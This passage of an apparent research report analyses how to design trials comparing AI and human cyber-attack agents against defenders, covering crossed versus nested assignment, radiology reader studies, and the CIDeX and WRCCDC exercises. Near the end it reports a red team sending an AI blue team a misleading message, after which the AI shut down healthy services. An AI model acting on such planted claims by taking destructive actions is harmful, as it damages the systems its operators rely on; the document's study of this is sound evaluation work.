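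How much defenders' scores differed also depended on the attacker. Against the minimax attacker, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 33 points, close to the 35 observed. Against the random attacker, each extra round of watching was worth 5.5 points on average. The number of rounds in which participants watched had a standard deviation of 19, which would produce a standard deviation of about 105 points in scores before adding luck. Participants' habits probably varied equally in both groups, but they mattered only against the random attacker.

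Moisan and Gonzalez also varied what participants knew about the payoffs. When the defender watched and the attacker hacked, some participants received three points. Others had a 65% chance of winning ten points and a 35% chance of losing ten, which also averages three points. Only some of this second group knew the odds.

When payoffs were certain, participants finished with about the same average score against the adaptive attacker (163 points) as against the random one (159). When payoffs were uncertain, the average against the adaptive attacker fell to 124 if participants knew the odds and 107 if they didn't, while the average for these two conditions against the random attacker was about 155. The adaptive attacker therefore looked stronger than the random one only when payoffs were uncertain. This interaction was statistically significant (p < 0.01) but accounted for only about 1% of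 the variance in final points.

Defenders on a real network rarely know exactly what an action will achieve. If the result also holds on real networks, tests that give defenders clear and immediate feedback would understate the advantage of an attacker that adapts.

### A learning attacker and eighty human defenders

The adaptive attacker follows a fixed formula, but an attacker can also learn its strategy from experience. In *A Cyber-War Between Bots*, Du, Prebot and colleagues (2023) gave a simulated attacker the same kind of memory-based model that others have used for defenders. This attacker could be harder to stop than a carefully designed one with a fixed strategy. The simulation had no human defenders, so it can't show whether people would also find the learning attacker harder to stop.

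*Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, October 2026) put people against an attacker controlled by a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns from its rewards how much each action is worth. The attacker acted mostly at random in the early rounds, then relied increasingly on what it had learned.

Eighty Mechanical Turk workers who reported jobs in software and IT services each played 40 rounds. The network had six nodes, representing weaknesses in a cloud system, and each held a different amount of data. In every round, the defender chose one node to protect and the attacker chose one to attack. The attack succeeded unless they chose the same node. The score was the share of data that remained protected.

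Half of the players saw the payoffs and the result of each round. The other half also saw forecasts from a model of the attacker, showing where an attack might lead. Mean protection was 0.859 with the forecasts and 0.853 without them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.006 to 0.019, so the forecasts may have helped slightly or not at all. The players chose which version of the task to accept, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

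Both scores are high partly because at most one node could fall in each round. If the attacker and the defender had both chosen nodes at random, mean protection would have been 0.861. The real attacker didn't always choose at random, so a random defender might have scored lower against it than the players did. Even so, a score of 0.86 isn't evidence of good defence.

The players' habits were easier to detect than any effect of the forecasts. A player choosing at random would return to the node they had just protected 17% of the time. After a successful defence, players with the forecasts returned to it 36% of the time and those without them 27%. After a failure, the figures were 13% and 8%. Players usually moved in either case, but more often after a failure. Automated defenders in matching simulations showed no comparable pattern.

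Aref and colleagues suggest that this fits prospect theory, in which losses weigh more heavily than equal gains, but acknowledge that a simple habit of staying after a win and moving after a loss would explain it just as well. For a trial, the cause matters less than whether an attacker can exploit the habit. An attacker that noticed a failed defence and then struck the node the player had just protected would find it unguarded 87 to 92% of the time, compared with 83% if the player chose at random. This advantage is small, but it would be greater against people than against the automated defenders. No attacker in the experiment deliberately used this tactic.

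People had higher average protection than the automated defenders in the first ten rounds, lower in the next ten, and higher again in the last twenty. An organiser who reported only rounds 11 to 20 would therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who reported the end of the game. The differences were small, and the scores overlapped throughout. The researchers treat the comparison as descriptive because 40 people differ from one another in a way that 40 runs of the same program don't.

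A learning attacker also makes defenders harder to compare. Because it adapts to what happens in the game, two players with different habits may face different strategies by the later rounds. If one loses more data, they may be the weaker defender, or the attacker may have happened to learn faster against them. An AI agent that adapts within a run would create the same problem in a live trial. Organisers could reduce it by resetting the agent before each run and giving every blue team several runs.

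### How strong the evidence for interaction is

These experiments show that the gap between two attackers depends on how the defenders play and what they know. Under the rules of the Interactive Defense Game, Beeline does 60 points more damage than Meander to a defender who does nothing. It did 21 points more to the average player, and little or no more once players had practised. In Moisan and Gonzalez's game, the gap between the adaptive and random attackers grew from almost nothing to about 40 points when the payoffs became uncertain.

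The claim that two people with different styles would rank the same attackers in opposite orders is still an inference. No human player played scored games against more than one type of attacker, so nobody knows whether those who did well against Beeline would also have done well against Meander. The reversal in the table of watching and resting comes from two fixed rules. People are more flexible than that, and their initial style matters less the more they adjust. Participants watched in 82% of rounds against the random attacker and 67% against the adaptive one, which suggests that they partly adjusted to the attacker they faced.

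The missing experiment would use *crossed assignment*, in which every defender faces every attacker. Half of the players would face Meander first, to balance out any learning. The Interactive Defense Game would be practical for this because its scores are stable. With an intraclass correlation of 0.8, a player's average over seven episodes would have a reliability of about 0.97, so luck would have little effect on the comparison. If players' average losses to Beeline and Meander correlated at close to 1, general skill would explain nearly all the differences between players. If the correlation were 0.5, a player's result against one attacker would be a poor guide to their result against the other.

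Even if defence style and attacker type interact strongly among these players, the effect might be different among professionals. Style might matter less because experienced analysts may share enough training to defend in similar ways, or more because they have many more than four possible actions. In a live trial, an analyst can search old logs, ask a colleague about a strange login or quietly watch an intruder before responding. The game would record all of these as passive play, although any of them might stop the attack.

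## How defender spread changes a comparison of two attack agents

In the Interactive Defense Game, players lost 56 points on average to Beeline and 35 to Meander, with standard deviations of 51 and 30 points. Scores varied so much that an organiser who tested each attacker against a single player could easily see Meander do more damage than Beeline.

If one player faces Beeline and another faces Meander, the difference between their losses averages 21 points, with a standard deviation of √(50.73² + 30.40²), or about 59 points. If losses follow bell curves, about 36% of such trials would rank the attackers in the wrong order. With *n* players per attacker, the standard deviation of the difference in average losses falls to about 59/√*n* points.

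| Players per attacker | Standard deviation of the measured gap | Trials in which Meander looks stronger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 points | 36% |
| 3 | 34 points | 27% |
| 10 | 19 points | 13% |
| 60 | 8 points | under 1% |

To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between the two attackers, organisers would need about 60 players per attacker, roughly as many as Prebot and colleagues had.

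The bell curve is a rough approximation here. Losses can only range from 0 to 160 points against Beeline and from 0 to 100 against Meander, but bell curves with these averages and standard deviations would put about 13% of players below zero. Exponential distributions, which start at zero and have a long upper tail, give 38% for one player per attacker and 29% for three, so the shape of the distribution makes little difference.

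More episodes per player would make little difference either, because about 80% of the variance comes from stable differences between players. If each of the two players defended seven times and the organiser averaged their losses, the chance of a wrong ranking would fall only from 36% to 35%.

Small trials can mislead even when their results are statistically significant. With three players per attacker, even an organiser who knew the standard deviations in advance would need a measured gap of more than 67 points for significance, which is over three times the true gap. About 10% of trials would reach significance, and one in 20 of those would wrongly show Meander as the more damaging attacker. Gelman argues more generally in *The Failure of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing When Studying Incremental Changes* that when effects are small and measurements noisy, results that pass a significance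 test exaggerate the effect and often have the wrong sign.

The gap between Beeline and Meander is about half a standard deviation, and two versions of the same AI agent might differ by much less. Aref and colleagues calculate that with 40 players per group, they had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.63 standard deviations or more. They estimate that detecting a gap of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175 players per group.

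### The parts of a result

A simple model separates the sources of error in a trial:

result = mean + agent + defender + interaction + run error

The mean is the average result over all agents and defenders. The agent term is how much better or worse this agent does than the average agent, which is what the organiser wants to compare. The defender term is how much this defender raises or lowers every agent's result. The interaction is the extra effect of pairing this defender with this agent. Run error covers whatever changes from one run to the next, including the agent's randomness.

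Let D, I and E be the variances of the defender, interaction and run-error terms. Suppose each agent faces *n* defenders, and each defender plays *r* runs against it. An agent's mean result then averages *n* defender effects, *n* interactions and *n* × *r* run errors, so its variance is (D + I + E/*r*)/*n*.

Under nested assignment, the two agents face different defenders, so their errors are independent and the variances add:

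variance of the difference = (2/*n*)(D + I + E/*r*)

Under crossed assignment, the same *n* defenders face both agents. A strong defender lowers both averages by the same amount, and the defender term disappears when the organiser subtracts one average from the other:

variance of the difference = (2/*n*)(I + E/*r*)

Adding defenders reduces the error from differences in overall defender skill (D), from differences in how well each defender handles a particular agent (I), and from run-to-run variation (E). Adding runs with the same defenders reduces only E. Having every defender face both agents removes D but not I, because a defender who does unusually well against one agent still distorts the comparison.

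### Dividing up the same number of runs

Suppose a trial scores an agent's progress from 0 to 100, and that D = 50, I = 20 and E = 30. These invented variances add up to 100, so scores from single runs against randomly chosen defenders have a standard deviation of 10 points. Agent B's true average score is five points higher than agent A's. Each agent runs ten times against each of three defenders.

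Under nested assignment, the variance of the difference is (2/3)(50 + 20 + 3) = 48.7, for a standard error of 7.0 points. Under crossed assignment, the variance is (2/3)(20 + 3) = 15.3, for a standard error of 3.9 points. The weaker agent appears better in 24% of nested trials and 10% of crossed ones.

The crossed trial also needs only three people instead of six. If all six people from the nested trial faced each agent five times, the organiser would still have 60 runs, but the chance of a wrong ranking would be less than 5%.

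The next table keeps the number of runs at 30 per agent and changes how many defenders share them.

| Defenders facing each agent | Runs per defender against that agent | Wrong ranking, nested | Wrong ranking, crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 34% | 22% |
| 3 | 10 | 24% | 10% |
| 10 | 3 | 11% | 2% |
| 30 | 1 | 3% | 0.3% |

With three defenders, the chance of ranking the two agents wrongly would be 23% under nested assignment and about 9% under crossed assignment, even with unlimited runs. For an 80% chance of a significant result with ten runs per defender against each agent, the organiser would need about 94 defenders under nested assignment and 17 under crossed.

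The 22% in the first row comes almost entirely from interaction. With I = 20, the true gap between the two agents varies from defender to defender with a standard deviation of √40, or 6.3 points. Agent B is more effective on average, but agent A is more effective against about 21% of defenders. If the organiser's only defender is one of them, more runs won't correct the ranking.

No player faced both Beeline and Meander in scored games, so we don't know how much it would help to have each player face both. Suppose one player faced each attacker seven times, and stable differences between players made up 80% of the variance in losses to each attacker. If players' typical losses to the two attackers were perfectly correlated, the chance of ranking the attackers wrongly would be about 15%. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 30%, hardly better than the 35% chance if a different player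 faced each attacker. Some error would remain even with perfect correlation because losses to Beeline vary more between players, so the gap between the attackers is larger for weak players than for strong ones.

Crossing also lets defenders use what they learned from the first agent against the second, which the model does not account for. Varying the order balances this on average, but an agent that depends on surprise can surprise each defender only once. If the two agents use similar methods, whichever comes second will probably look weaker than it would against fresh defenders. Nested assignment may then be better if the organiser can recruit enough people.

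### Thirty runs that count as four

In the nested example, the average of 30 runs of one agent has a variance of 24.3, while a single run against a newly chosen defender has a variance of 100. The 30 runs therefore give about as much information as four runs against four different defenders.

Statisticians call this the *effective sample size*. For N runs divided equally among defenders, with *r* runs each, it is N/(1 + (*r* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the intraclass correlation of results against one agent. Here ρ is (50 + 20)/100 = 0.7, which includes both a defender's general skill and their interaction with the agent because both stay the same across that defender's runs against it. The 30 runs would count as 3.7 independent runs if ρ were 0.8, as in the Interactive Defense Game, and as 30 if ρ were 0.

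An organiser needs a value of ρ from a similar task, but few have been published. Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, report an intraclass correlation of 0.255 from an exercise in which 33 security professionals attacked a simulated company network. At that value, 30 runs would count as about nine independent runs. But the participants were attackers, and the figure describes how often each of them used 11 kinds of technique. The rest of the variance came from differences between techniques rather than repeated runs, so the figure doesn't show how consistent a defender's results would be.

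Organisers who treat the 30 runs per agent as independent will typically calculate a standard error of about 2.3 points for the difference between the agents, when the true figure is 7.0. Even if the two agents were identical, about half of the trials analysed this way would show a significant difference, instead of the intended 5%.

Psychologists have argued about a version of this error for decades. Clark (1973), in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, criticised researchers who tested people on a selection of words and then drew conclusions about language in general. Their statistics allowed for the chance that other people would respond differently, but not that other words would produce a different result. They treated people as a *random* factor (a sample from a larger population) and words as a *fixed* factor (the only words of interest).

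In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) extended the criticism to experiments on attitudes. For example, a researcher may study attitudes to Black and White people by showing participants photographs of particular people from each group. If the photographs differ in other ways, such as how friendly the faces look, a different set could reverse the result. In *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) give models for crossed and nested designs and warn that the usual methods can seriously bias the test of an effect.

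Defenders in a live trial are like the words or photographs used in a psychology experiment: the organiser chooses a few but usually wants to draw a conclusion about many others. Wells and Windschitl (1999) argue that researchers need several instances of a category whenever the instances may differ from one another. In the most extreme case, each agent faces only one blue team, and a different one. Any difference between the agents is then mixed up with the difference between the teams, and no analysis of the runs can separate the two.

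Likewise, if both agents attack only one network, the trial can't show whether the agent that did better would also do better on other networks. The organiser could add terms to the statistical model for the network and its interaction with each agent, but would need runs on several networks to estimate them.

### Radiologists reading the same scans

Medical researchers have tested this kind of model much more thoroughly. To compare two imaging methods, they ask several doctors ("readers") to look for disease in scans from many patients ("cases"). A reader's skill affects the result in much the same way as a defender's. *Multireader multicase* studies account for this, and the US Food and Drug Administration often recommends them for validating new technology, according to *G4 & the balanced metric family*.

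Radiologists differ a lot in how accurately they read the same images. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* reports results for 28 radiologists who each read the same 200 mammograms. Sensitivity averaged 84% and ranged from 63% to 97%. Specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, averaged 64% and ranged from 34% to 85%.

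Luck accounts for some of the spread in sensitivity. Only about 30 of the women had cancer, so even equally able readers' scores would have a standard deviation of roughly seven percentage points. About 170 women did not have cancer, so luck would move specificity by only about four points, far too little to explain the 51-point range. There is therefore stronger evidence that the readers differed in how often they raised false alarms than in how many cancers they caught. Similarly, the seven who did not routinely read mammograms had about the same average sensitivity as the others but lower specificity (56% against 66%).

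*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) describes software for planning such studies. Its model has the same terms as the one for attack agents, with an imaging test in place of the agent and a reader in place of the defender. It also accounts for the correlation between readers' errors that arises because they judge the same cases.

Hillis and Schartz give the example of a study in which five radiologists used two kinds of magnetic resonance imaging to look for tears in the aorta in 114 patients. The study measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a radiologist rates a randomly chosen patient with the disease as more suspicious than one without it. The two methods scored 0.941 and 0.897, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052), so Hillis and Schartz calculated how large a new study would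 have to be for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05.

| Assignment | Readers in total | Patients | Readings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed: each reader uses both methods | 8 | 134 | 2,144 |
| Nested: each reader uses one method | 20 | 135 | 2,700 |

For a crossed design, users don't enter the reader variance into the software, because that variance drops out of the calculation, as D does. For a nested design, the software adds the reader and interaction variances.

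Recruiting more patients can't easily make up for having few readers. In the crossed design, the study would need 170 patients with six readers and 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 patients would not be enough. One reason is that three readers give a very poor estimate of how much readers vary, so the measured difference has to be much larger to be significant. In the crossed example with agents A and B, the true gap is five points, but a trial with three defenders would typically need a measured gap of about 17 points to reach significance.

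Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for conclusions about readers in general. A systematic review, *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, found that studies had a median of six readers and that 69% had fewer than ten. Organisers of live intrusion trials will probably find it even harder to recruit defenders, since one intrusion can take hours and a radiologist can read many scans in that time.

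Some comparisons can't be crossed because each person belongs to only one of the groups being compared. Hillis and Soh's *Obuchowski-Rockette analysis for Multi-Reader Multi-Case (MRMC) readers-nested-in-test study design* analyses a study in which 53 Australian and 15 Singaporean radiologists read the same set of breast images. The researchers had to compare separate groups of readers, one from each country. A trial that compares how bank and hospital defenders cope with one agent would have the same structure. A trial of two agents against the same kind of defender can usually be crossed, with each defender facing both agents.

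Radiology also provides evidence of interaction. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tested 140 radiologists on chest X-rays with and without an AI assistant. Sensitivity without it ranged from 20% to 93%. The radiologists estimated the probability of each condition, and the researchers measured their average error on a 100-point scale. The assistant reduced the error by as much as 1.4 points for some radiologists and increased it by as much as 1.3 for others.

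Part of this range must be noise, so Yu and colleagues adjusted each estimate for measurement error. After the adjustment, the half of the radiologists who gained most from the assistant improved by an average of 0.47 points, while the other half did worse by 0.36 points. A study with three or four radiologists could therefore have found that the assistant helped or that it did harm, depending on who took part. Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would benefit.

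Yu and colleagues also show how easily researchers can find a false interaction. Weaker radiologists seemed to benefit significantly more from the assistant when the same cases were used to measure both their unaided skill and the benefit, but the relationship was no longer significant when separate cases were used. A radiologist who has bad luck on the unaided cases looks weak, and then appears to improve on the aided cases with only average luck. An organiser who wants to know whether the gap between two agents is larger for weak defenders should likewise measure the defenders' skill in separate runs.

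Run error could be larger in a live intrusion trial than in a radiology study, because a defender's early decision can change everything the agent does afterwards, whereas an X-ray doesn't react to the person reading it. Radiologists can also wait between readings until they have forgotten the images, but defenders may remember an agent's habits for much longer.

### Opponents that are too weak or too strong

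The additive model assumes that the gap between two agents doesn't depend on the defenders' overall skill. This can't hold near the ends of a scale. If the defenders are so weak that both agents nearly always succeed, the better agent's success rate can be only slightly higher, which is called a *ceiling effect*. A *floor effect* occurs when the defenders stop both agents nearly every time.

A common model for yes-or-no outcomes shows how large these effects can be. If *a* is the agent's ability and *d* is the defender's skill, the agent's chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(*d* − *a*)). The chance is 50% when *a* and *d* are equal and approaches 0% or 100% as the gap between them grows. The table compares an agent with *a* = 0 and a better one with *a* = 1. The last column gives the number of runs per agent needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference if all the defenders have the same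 skill.

| Defender skill | Weaker agent succeeds | Better agent succeeds | Gap | Runs needed per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (weak) | 95% | 98% | 3 points | about 570 |
| 0.5 (moderate) | 38% | 62% | 24 points | about 60 |
| 4 (strong) | 2% | 5% | 3 points | about 570 |

The agents are the same in every row, and the defenders within each row are identical. A trial against weak defenders could find no significant difference between the agents while a trial against moderate defenders found a large one, even if both were run correctly.

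Spread also affects the gap between the two agents' success rates. If half of the defenders have a skill of −3 and half have a skill of 4, the average is 0.5, the same as in the middle row, but the weaker agent succeeds in 49% of runs and the better one in 51%. Almost every run is nearly certain to go one way. The organiser would have to look at the results for each defender to see this, because overall success rates near 50% could make the trial look well balanced.

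These effects can also look like interaction. In the table, the gap ranges from 3 to 24 percentage points depending on the defender, so an analysis of success rates would find that I is greater than zero, even though no defender in this model has a style that suits one agent. The better agent's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are 2.7 times the other agent's in every row. But if one defender truly does better against one agent and another defender does better against the other, converting to odds can't remove the reversal.

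*Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model* reports a possible ceiling effect in two radiologists who were given the same AI assistance. The one who had performed worse without it improved significantly in accuracy and sensitivity, while the other did not. With only two people, the difference could easily be due to chance or another cause, such as how much each trusted the model.

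A 2026 review, *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, also found across many studies that trainees, junior doctors and other non-specialists generally gained most from AI assistance, and experts gained less. Yu and colleagues found no link between experience and benefit, but all of their participants were radiologists, while the review compared specialists with people who rarely interpret scans. A difference in skill may have to be large before its effect on the benefit is visible.

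Scoring rules can also bunch results near one end of the scale. Aref and colleagues note that the high protection scores in their game left little room to separate the defenders. Organisers can check for this with a few pilot runs. If both agents succeed nearly every time, a harder objective or a stronger blue team should reveal more of the difference between them.

### Noise to remove or risk to measure

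In a trial to find out which of two agents is the more capable attacker, differences between defenders are noise. The organiser should remove as much of this variation, D, as possible by having each defender face both agents. If that isn't practical, the organiser should screen defenders and match them across agents by skill. The difference between the agents will usually be clearest against defenders of moderate skill.

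If the aim is to estimate how often an agent would succeed against real organisations, the spread in defender skill is part of what the organiser wants to measure, because some organisations have excellent defenders and some have almost none. Recruiting a uniform blue team would make the results more precise, but they would only show how the agent performs against defenders of that skill level. Under the success model above, the better agent would succeed 5% of the time against only strong defenders and about half the time against an equal mix of strong and weak ones.

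Crossing doesn't help with this estimate because defender differences cancel only when one agent's score is subtracted from the other's. In the example with D = 50, each agent's average has a standard error of 4.9 points under either design. With three defenders, the 95% confidence interval would typically extend about 21 points on each side. The crossed trial could rank the two agents fairly well but give the organiser little idea of how either would do against a typical defender.

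Two agents with the same average success rate can also threaten different organisations. One might succeed half the time against every defender, while another might always beat the weaker half of defenders and never beat the stronger half. Both average 50%, but the second would be twice as likely to breach a poorly defended hospital and would never breach a well-defended bank. A criminal who can choose targets would avoid the bank, so the 50% average would underestimate how often the second agent succeeds in practice.

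Small differences between success rates near zero can also matter for risk, even though they are hard to detect. Against strong defenders, the two agents in the table succeed in 1.8% and 4.7% of attacks. If each agent attacked 50 organisations with strong defenders once each, and the attacks were independent, the weaker agent would have a 60% chance of at least one success and the better agent a 91% chance. Yet in about a quarter of trials with 20 runs per agent against these defenders, neither agent would succeed at all.

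An organisation testing its own SOC wants to know only about its own defenders, so it doesn't need to treat them as a sample of defenders in general. In the crossed example, the standard error of the gap between the agents is 1.4 points for those three defenders, compared with 3.9 for defenders in general. Hillis and Schartz show the same effect in an imaging study with five readers, which needs 213 patients to support a conclusion about radiologists in general but 126 for a conclusion about those five.

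The smaller study is legitimate if the researchers limit their claim to the defenders they tested. Hillis and Schartz complain that authors often fail to say which population of readers or patients their conclusions cover. A live trial could have the same flaw if an organiser tested two agents against one in-house team, calculated the error only from variation between runs, and claimed that one agent was better against human defenders in general. The result might be very reliable for that team but wrong for most others.

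## AI-made attacks against human teams in 2025 and 2026

Very few trials have pitted AI-made attacks against human defenders, and none of those described here was designed to rank attackers. The best-documented trial took place in 2025 at the Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise (CIDeX), Singapore's national cyber defence exercise. Six blue teams each faced two attacks written by people and one written by an AI system called AEGIS, on a network of 46 machines.

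### AI-written attacks at CIDeX

Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) built AEGIS, a system that writes attacks for cyber exercises, at a test centre of the Singapore Armed Forces. Experts took up to 30 person-months to write two attacks for a three-day exercise, and AEGIS cuts this work to days. It uses a language model to look for known weaknesses on each machine, tries them out, and searches for a sequence of steps that reaches a goal set by the exercise's designers.

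AEGIS had advantages that a real intruder lacks. It had access to every machine and could test each step separately before planning the whole attack. Its developers then chose three of its plans for the exercise, and AEGIS needed some human guidance to make its attacks evade detection. The developers also tried two other AI agents on the same network without inside knowledge, and neither spread beyond the first machine. Those agents used a model from September 2025, and newer models have since completed much harder ranges. CIDeX tested AI-written plans and did not test whether an AI agent could find its own way through a defended network.

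All six teams faced the same two human-written scenarios. Teams 1 to 3 also faced AEGIS scenario A, which combined two short attacks, and teams 4 to 6 faced scenario B, a single longer attack. The day after the exercise, participants rated each scenario they had faced on 12 statements, from 1 to 7. They did not know which scenario came from an AI system. Of the 129 people who had faced an AEGIS scenario, 75 gave usable answers, 8 to 17 per team.

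| | Human-written, average | AEGIS, average | Difference (90% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived learning | 5.51 | 5.48 | −0.027 (−0.27 to 0.22) |
| Engagement | 5.40 | 5.44 | 0.040 (−0.19 to 0.27) |
| Believability | 5.69 | 5.66 | −0.031 (−0.26 to 0.20) |
| Challenge | 5.51 | 5.50 | −0.015 (−0.24 to 0.21) |

The ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, so all four differences are below 0.05 standard deviations. Tung and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether the differences were smaller than a chosen margin of half a standard deviation. All four were well within it (p < 0.001).

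The comparison used a crossed design, in which each respondent rated both human-written and AI-written attacks. This allows a much more precise comparison, since the intraclass correlation of a person's ratings was between 0.76 and 0.83. At 0.8, comparing each person's ratings with their own should give intervals of about ±0.1. The published intervals are more than twice as wide, about what 225 ratings from 225 different people would give. The evidence that the averages are close may therefore be stronger than the paper suggests.

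The high correlation could also mean that the questionnaire poorly distinguished one scenario from another. A participant who answers 6 to every statement is perfectly consistent but reports no difference between any two attacks. Correlations among the four qualities in the table ranged from 0.83 to 0.90, so many people probably formed one overall opinion of each scenario. Many answers were also at the top of the scale.

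The two human-written scenarios could be used to check whether the questionnaire picks up large differences between attacks. According to the exercise's runbooks, one scenario compromised 11 machines and the other 28. The main results combine the ratings for both into one average, so they don't show whether participants rated the two differently.

### Ratings instead of detection times

The AEGIS scenarios compromised only three and four machines, but participants rated them as challenging as the human-written ones. Tung and colleagues suggest that simpler attacks may be enough for training. That may be right, but the ratings don't measure damage, and an attack on 28 machines can do far more damage than an attack on three.

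The ratings also can't show which attacks were harder to catch. A team that noticed an attack after five minutes and a team that didn't notice it until the end could both call it challenging. Participants filled in the questionnaire during a review session in which attackers and defenders work together, so some of their answers may reflect what they learned there. The paper gives no detection or containment times by team. Its result supports using AEGIS to write training exercises but provides almost no evidence of how well AEGIS would perform as an attacker.

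Suppose the organisers had scored each attack's progress against each team, and the scores varied as in the earlier worked example, with single-run results having a standard deviation of 10 points and stable team skill accounting for half the variance. If one kind of attack were truly five points more effective, the exercise could make these comparisons:

| Comparison | Teams | Chance of a wrong ranking |
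|---|---|---|
| Human-written against AEGIS | All six faced both | 8% |
| Scenario A against scenario B | Three faced each | 27% |
| A against B, after subtracting each team's average on the human-written scenarios | Three faced each | 24% |
| A against B, if an extra day had allowed all six teams to face both | All six would face both | 11% |

Even with perfect detection records, CIDeX would have been a poor test of scenario A against scenario B. Random assignment would have left a one in ten chance that the three strongest teams all faced the same AEGIS scenario. Scores on the human-written scenarios give some idea of each team's general skill, but subtracting them from the AEGIS scores adds their run-to-run noise, so the adjustment doesn't help much.

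Tung and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of the two scenarios from differences between the teams that faced them. A supplementary test found no significant interaction, but they say it had little statistical power.

### The 2026 Western Regional final

AI systems took part on both sides of the Western Regional final of the collegiate defence competition on 27 and 28 March 2026. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (qweary, 2026) is a participant's account. The author, a locksmith in his first year of red teaming, had built a "swarm" of cooperating AI agents that runs on Anthropic's model Claude. He chose the targets and decided how much the swarm could do without him.

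The nine blue teams were eight student teams and one team of 30 to 40 Claude agents, entered by two Anthropic research fellows. About 30 people attacked over the two days. Unlike at the national final, any attacker could attack any team, so all nine were exposed to the same mixture of human and AI-assisted attacks. The student teams also had AI help, because Anthropic gave each of them $100 of Claude use.

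This arrangement was close to crossed assignment. If the organisers had published each attacker's results against each team, a researcher could have compared AI-assisted attackers with the others while allowing for differences between the teams. But qweary gives no scores by team and reports only one placing, fifth for the AI team.

He says he submitted more than 30 findings on the first day, compared with five to ten per event before he had the swarm. The swarm probably caused some of the increase, but he also had more experience by then, and the network was much bigger than at earlier events that season, with nearly twice as many scored services.

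A total also doesn't show how the findings were spread across the teams. Thirty findings across nine teams average more than three each. If 24 came from two weak teams, the other seven would average less than one, and the swarm would look much less impressive against a competent defender.

The red team also varied its effort, with qweary adjusting his pace when the team's leader wanted more or less pressure on a particular team. If attackers press hardest on the teams that are doing well, those teams lose more points than they would under equal pressure, and the scores move closer together. A weak attacker sent to weak teams could then have as many successful attacks as a strong attacker sent to strong ones.

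### Attackers with and without the swarm

The red team included eight advanced cybersecurity students, four who used the swarm and four who did not, and qweary presents them as a natural comparison group. He calls the difference in output between operators with and without the swarm "immense" and says everyone who used or watched it agreed. But he built the tool, and he gives no figures for the eight students.

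Even with figures, the comparison would be weak. The students don't seem to have been assigned at random, and the more confident ones may have chosen the swarm. If assignment had been random and the swarm made no difference, all four users would outscore all four non-users in only one of 70 events on average. A result with any overlap between the groups would be hard to interpret, because with four people on each side, the true difference would have to be about 2.4 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected.

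The eight students also affected one another's results. qweary gave teammates access he had gained, which would have raised the scores of people without the swarm. An attacker who alerted a blue team could have made that team harder for everyone to attack afterwards. Technical problems also reduced the swarm's apparent benefit, because some students using it had trouble redirecting it and fell back on less effective methods.

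Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents at a 2026 hacking competition run by the training company Hack The Box. The strongest teams were the most likely to use agents, so comparing teams with and without them would attribute some of the users' skill to the agents. The competition had no defended network, but a live trial would have the same problem if red-team members chose their own tools.

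### The all-AI blue team

The AI team placed fifth, but its results were very uneven. According to qweary, it did worse than most student teams at keeping services running and lost more points to the red team. He believes it completed more business tasks than all the other teams combined, although the organisers judged more than half of its submissions nonsensical, hallucinated or incomplete. Unlike the student teams, it didn't have to defend some physical devices, because it couldn't connect to them.

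One incident suggests that the performance gap between AI and human defenders depends on the attacker. The red team sent the AI team a message hinting that some of its own services were compromised. Soon afterwards, the AI team began shutting down healthy services, and recovery took a long time. An attacker who can mislead a blue team may beat AI defenders easily but have less success against people who check the claim first. A technically stronger attacker who sends no messages might do better against people than against AI defenders. This is a single incident, and another attacker had just taken down the AI team's router, which may have contributed.

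Anthropic reports that Claude finished tenth of 28 in the Western qualifier in February 2025 and sixth of nine in that year's regional final. In the qualifier, the attackers targeted Claude less aggressively than the human teams. The table adds the two 2026 finals and gives 95% confidence intervals for the share of student teams Claude would beat, treating the student teams at each event as a random sample.

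| Final | AI team's place | Student teams beaten | Plausible share of similar teams beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, March 2025 | 6th of 9 | 3 of 8 | 9% to 76% |
| Western, March 2026 | 5th of 9 | 4 of 8 | 16% to 84% |
| National, April 2026 | 7th of 11 | 4 of 10 | 12% to 74% |

The AI defender's move from sixth to fifth in the Western final is not evidence that it improved, because the student teams change every year and one weaker opponent is enough to gain a place. It may have become worse relative to students at keeping services running. Anthropic says that in 2025 Claude kept its services up well enough to withstand attacks that hurt human teams more, but that in 2026 it did worse than most. However, the attackers also changed, and in 2026 they included someone who had studied the weaknesses of AI blue teams.

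### One blue team for each group of attackers

The national final in April 2026, which included ten student teams and an AI team of up to 32 Claude agents, assigned attackers differently. qweary (2026) says in *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* that two to four attackers targeted each blue team and almost never attacked another. This is close to fully nested assignment, in which each group of attackers faces only one blue team.

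The attackers who relied most on AI faced the AI blue team, not human defenders. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) describes two red-team veterans, David Cowen and Evan Anderson, who asked Claude to plan and carry out elaborate attacks. One agent broke into a machine while Cowen was out getting lunch. Because the defenders were AI, this success is not direct evidence about student teams. Cowen and Anderson also kept their agents focused on particular tasks and tried to catch serious mistakes, so the result reflects two experts working with AI.

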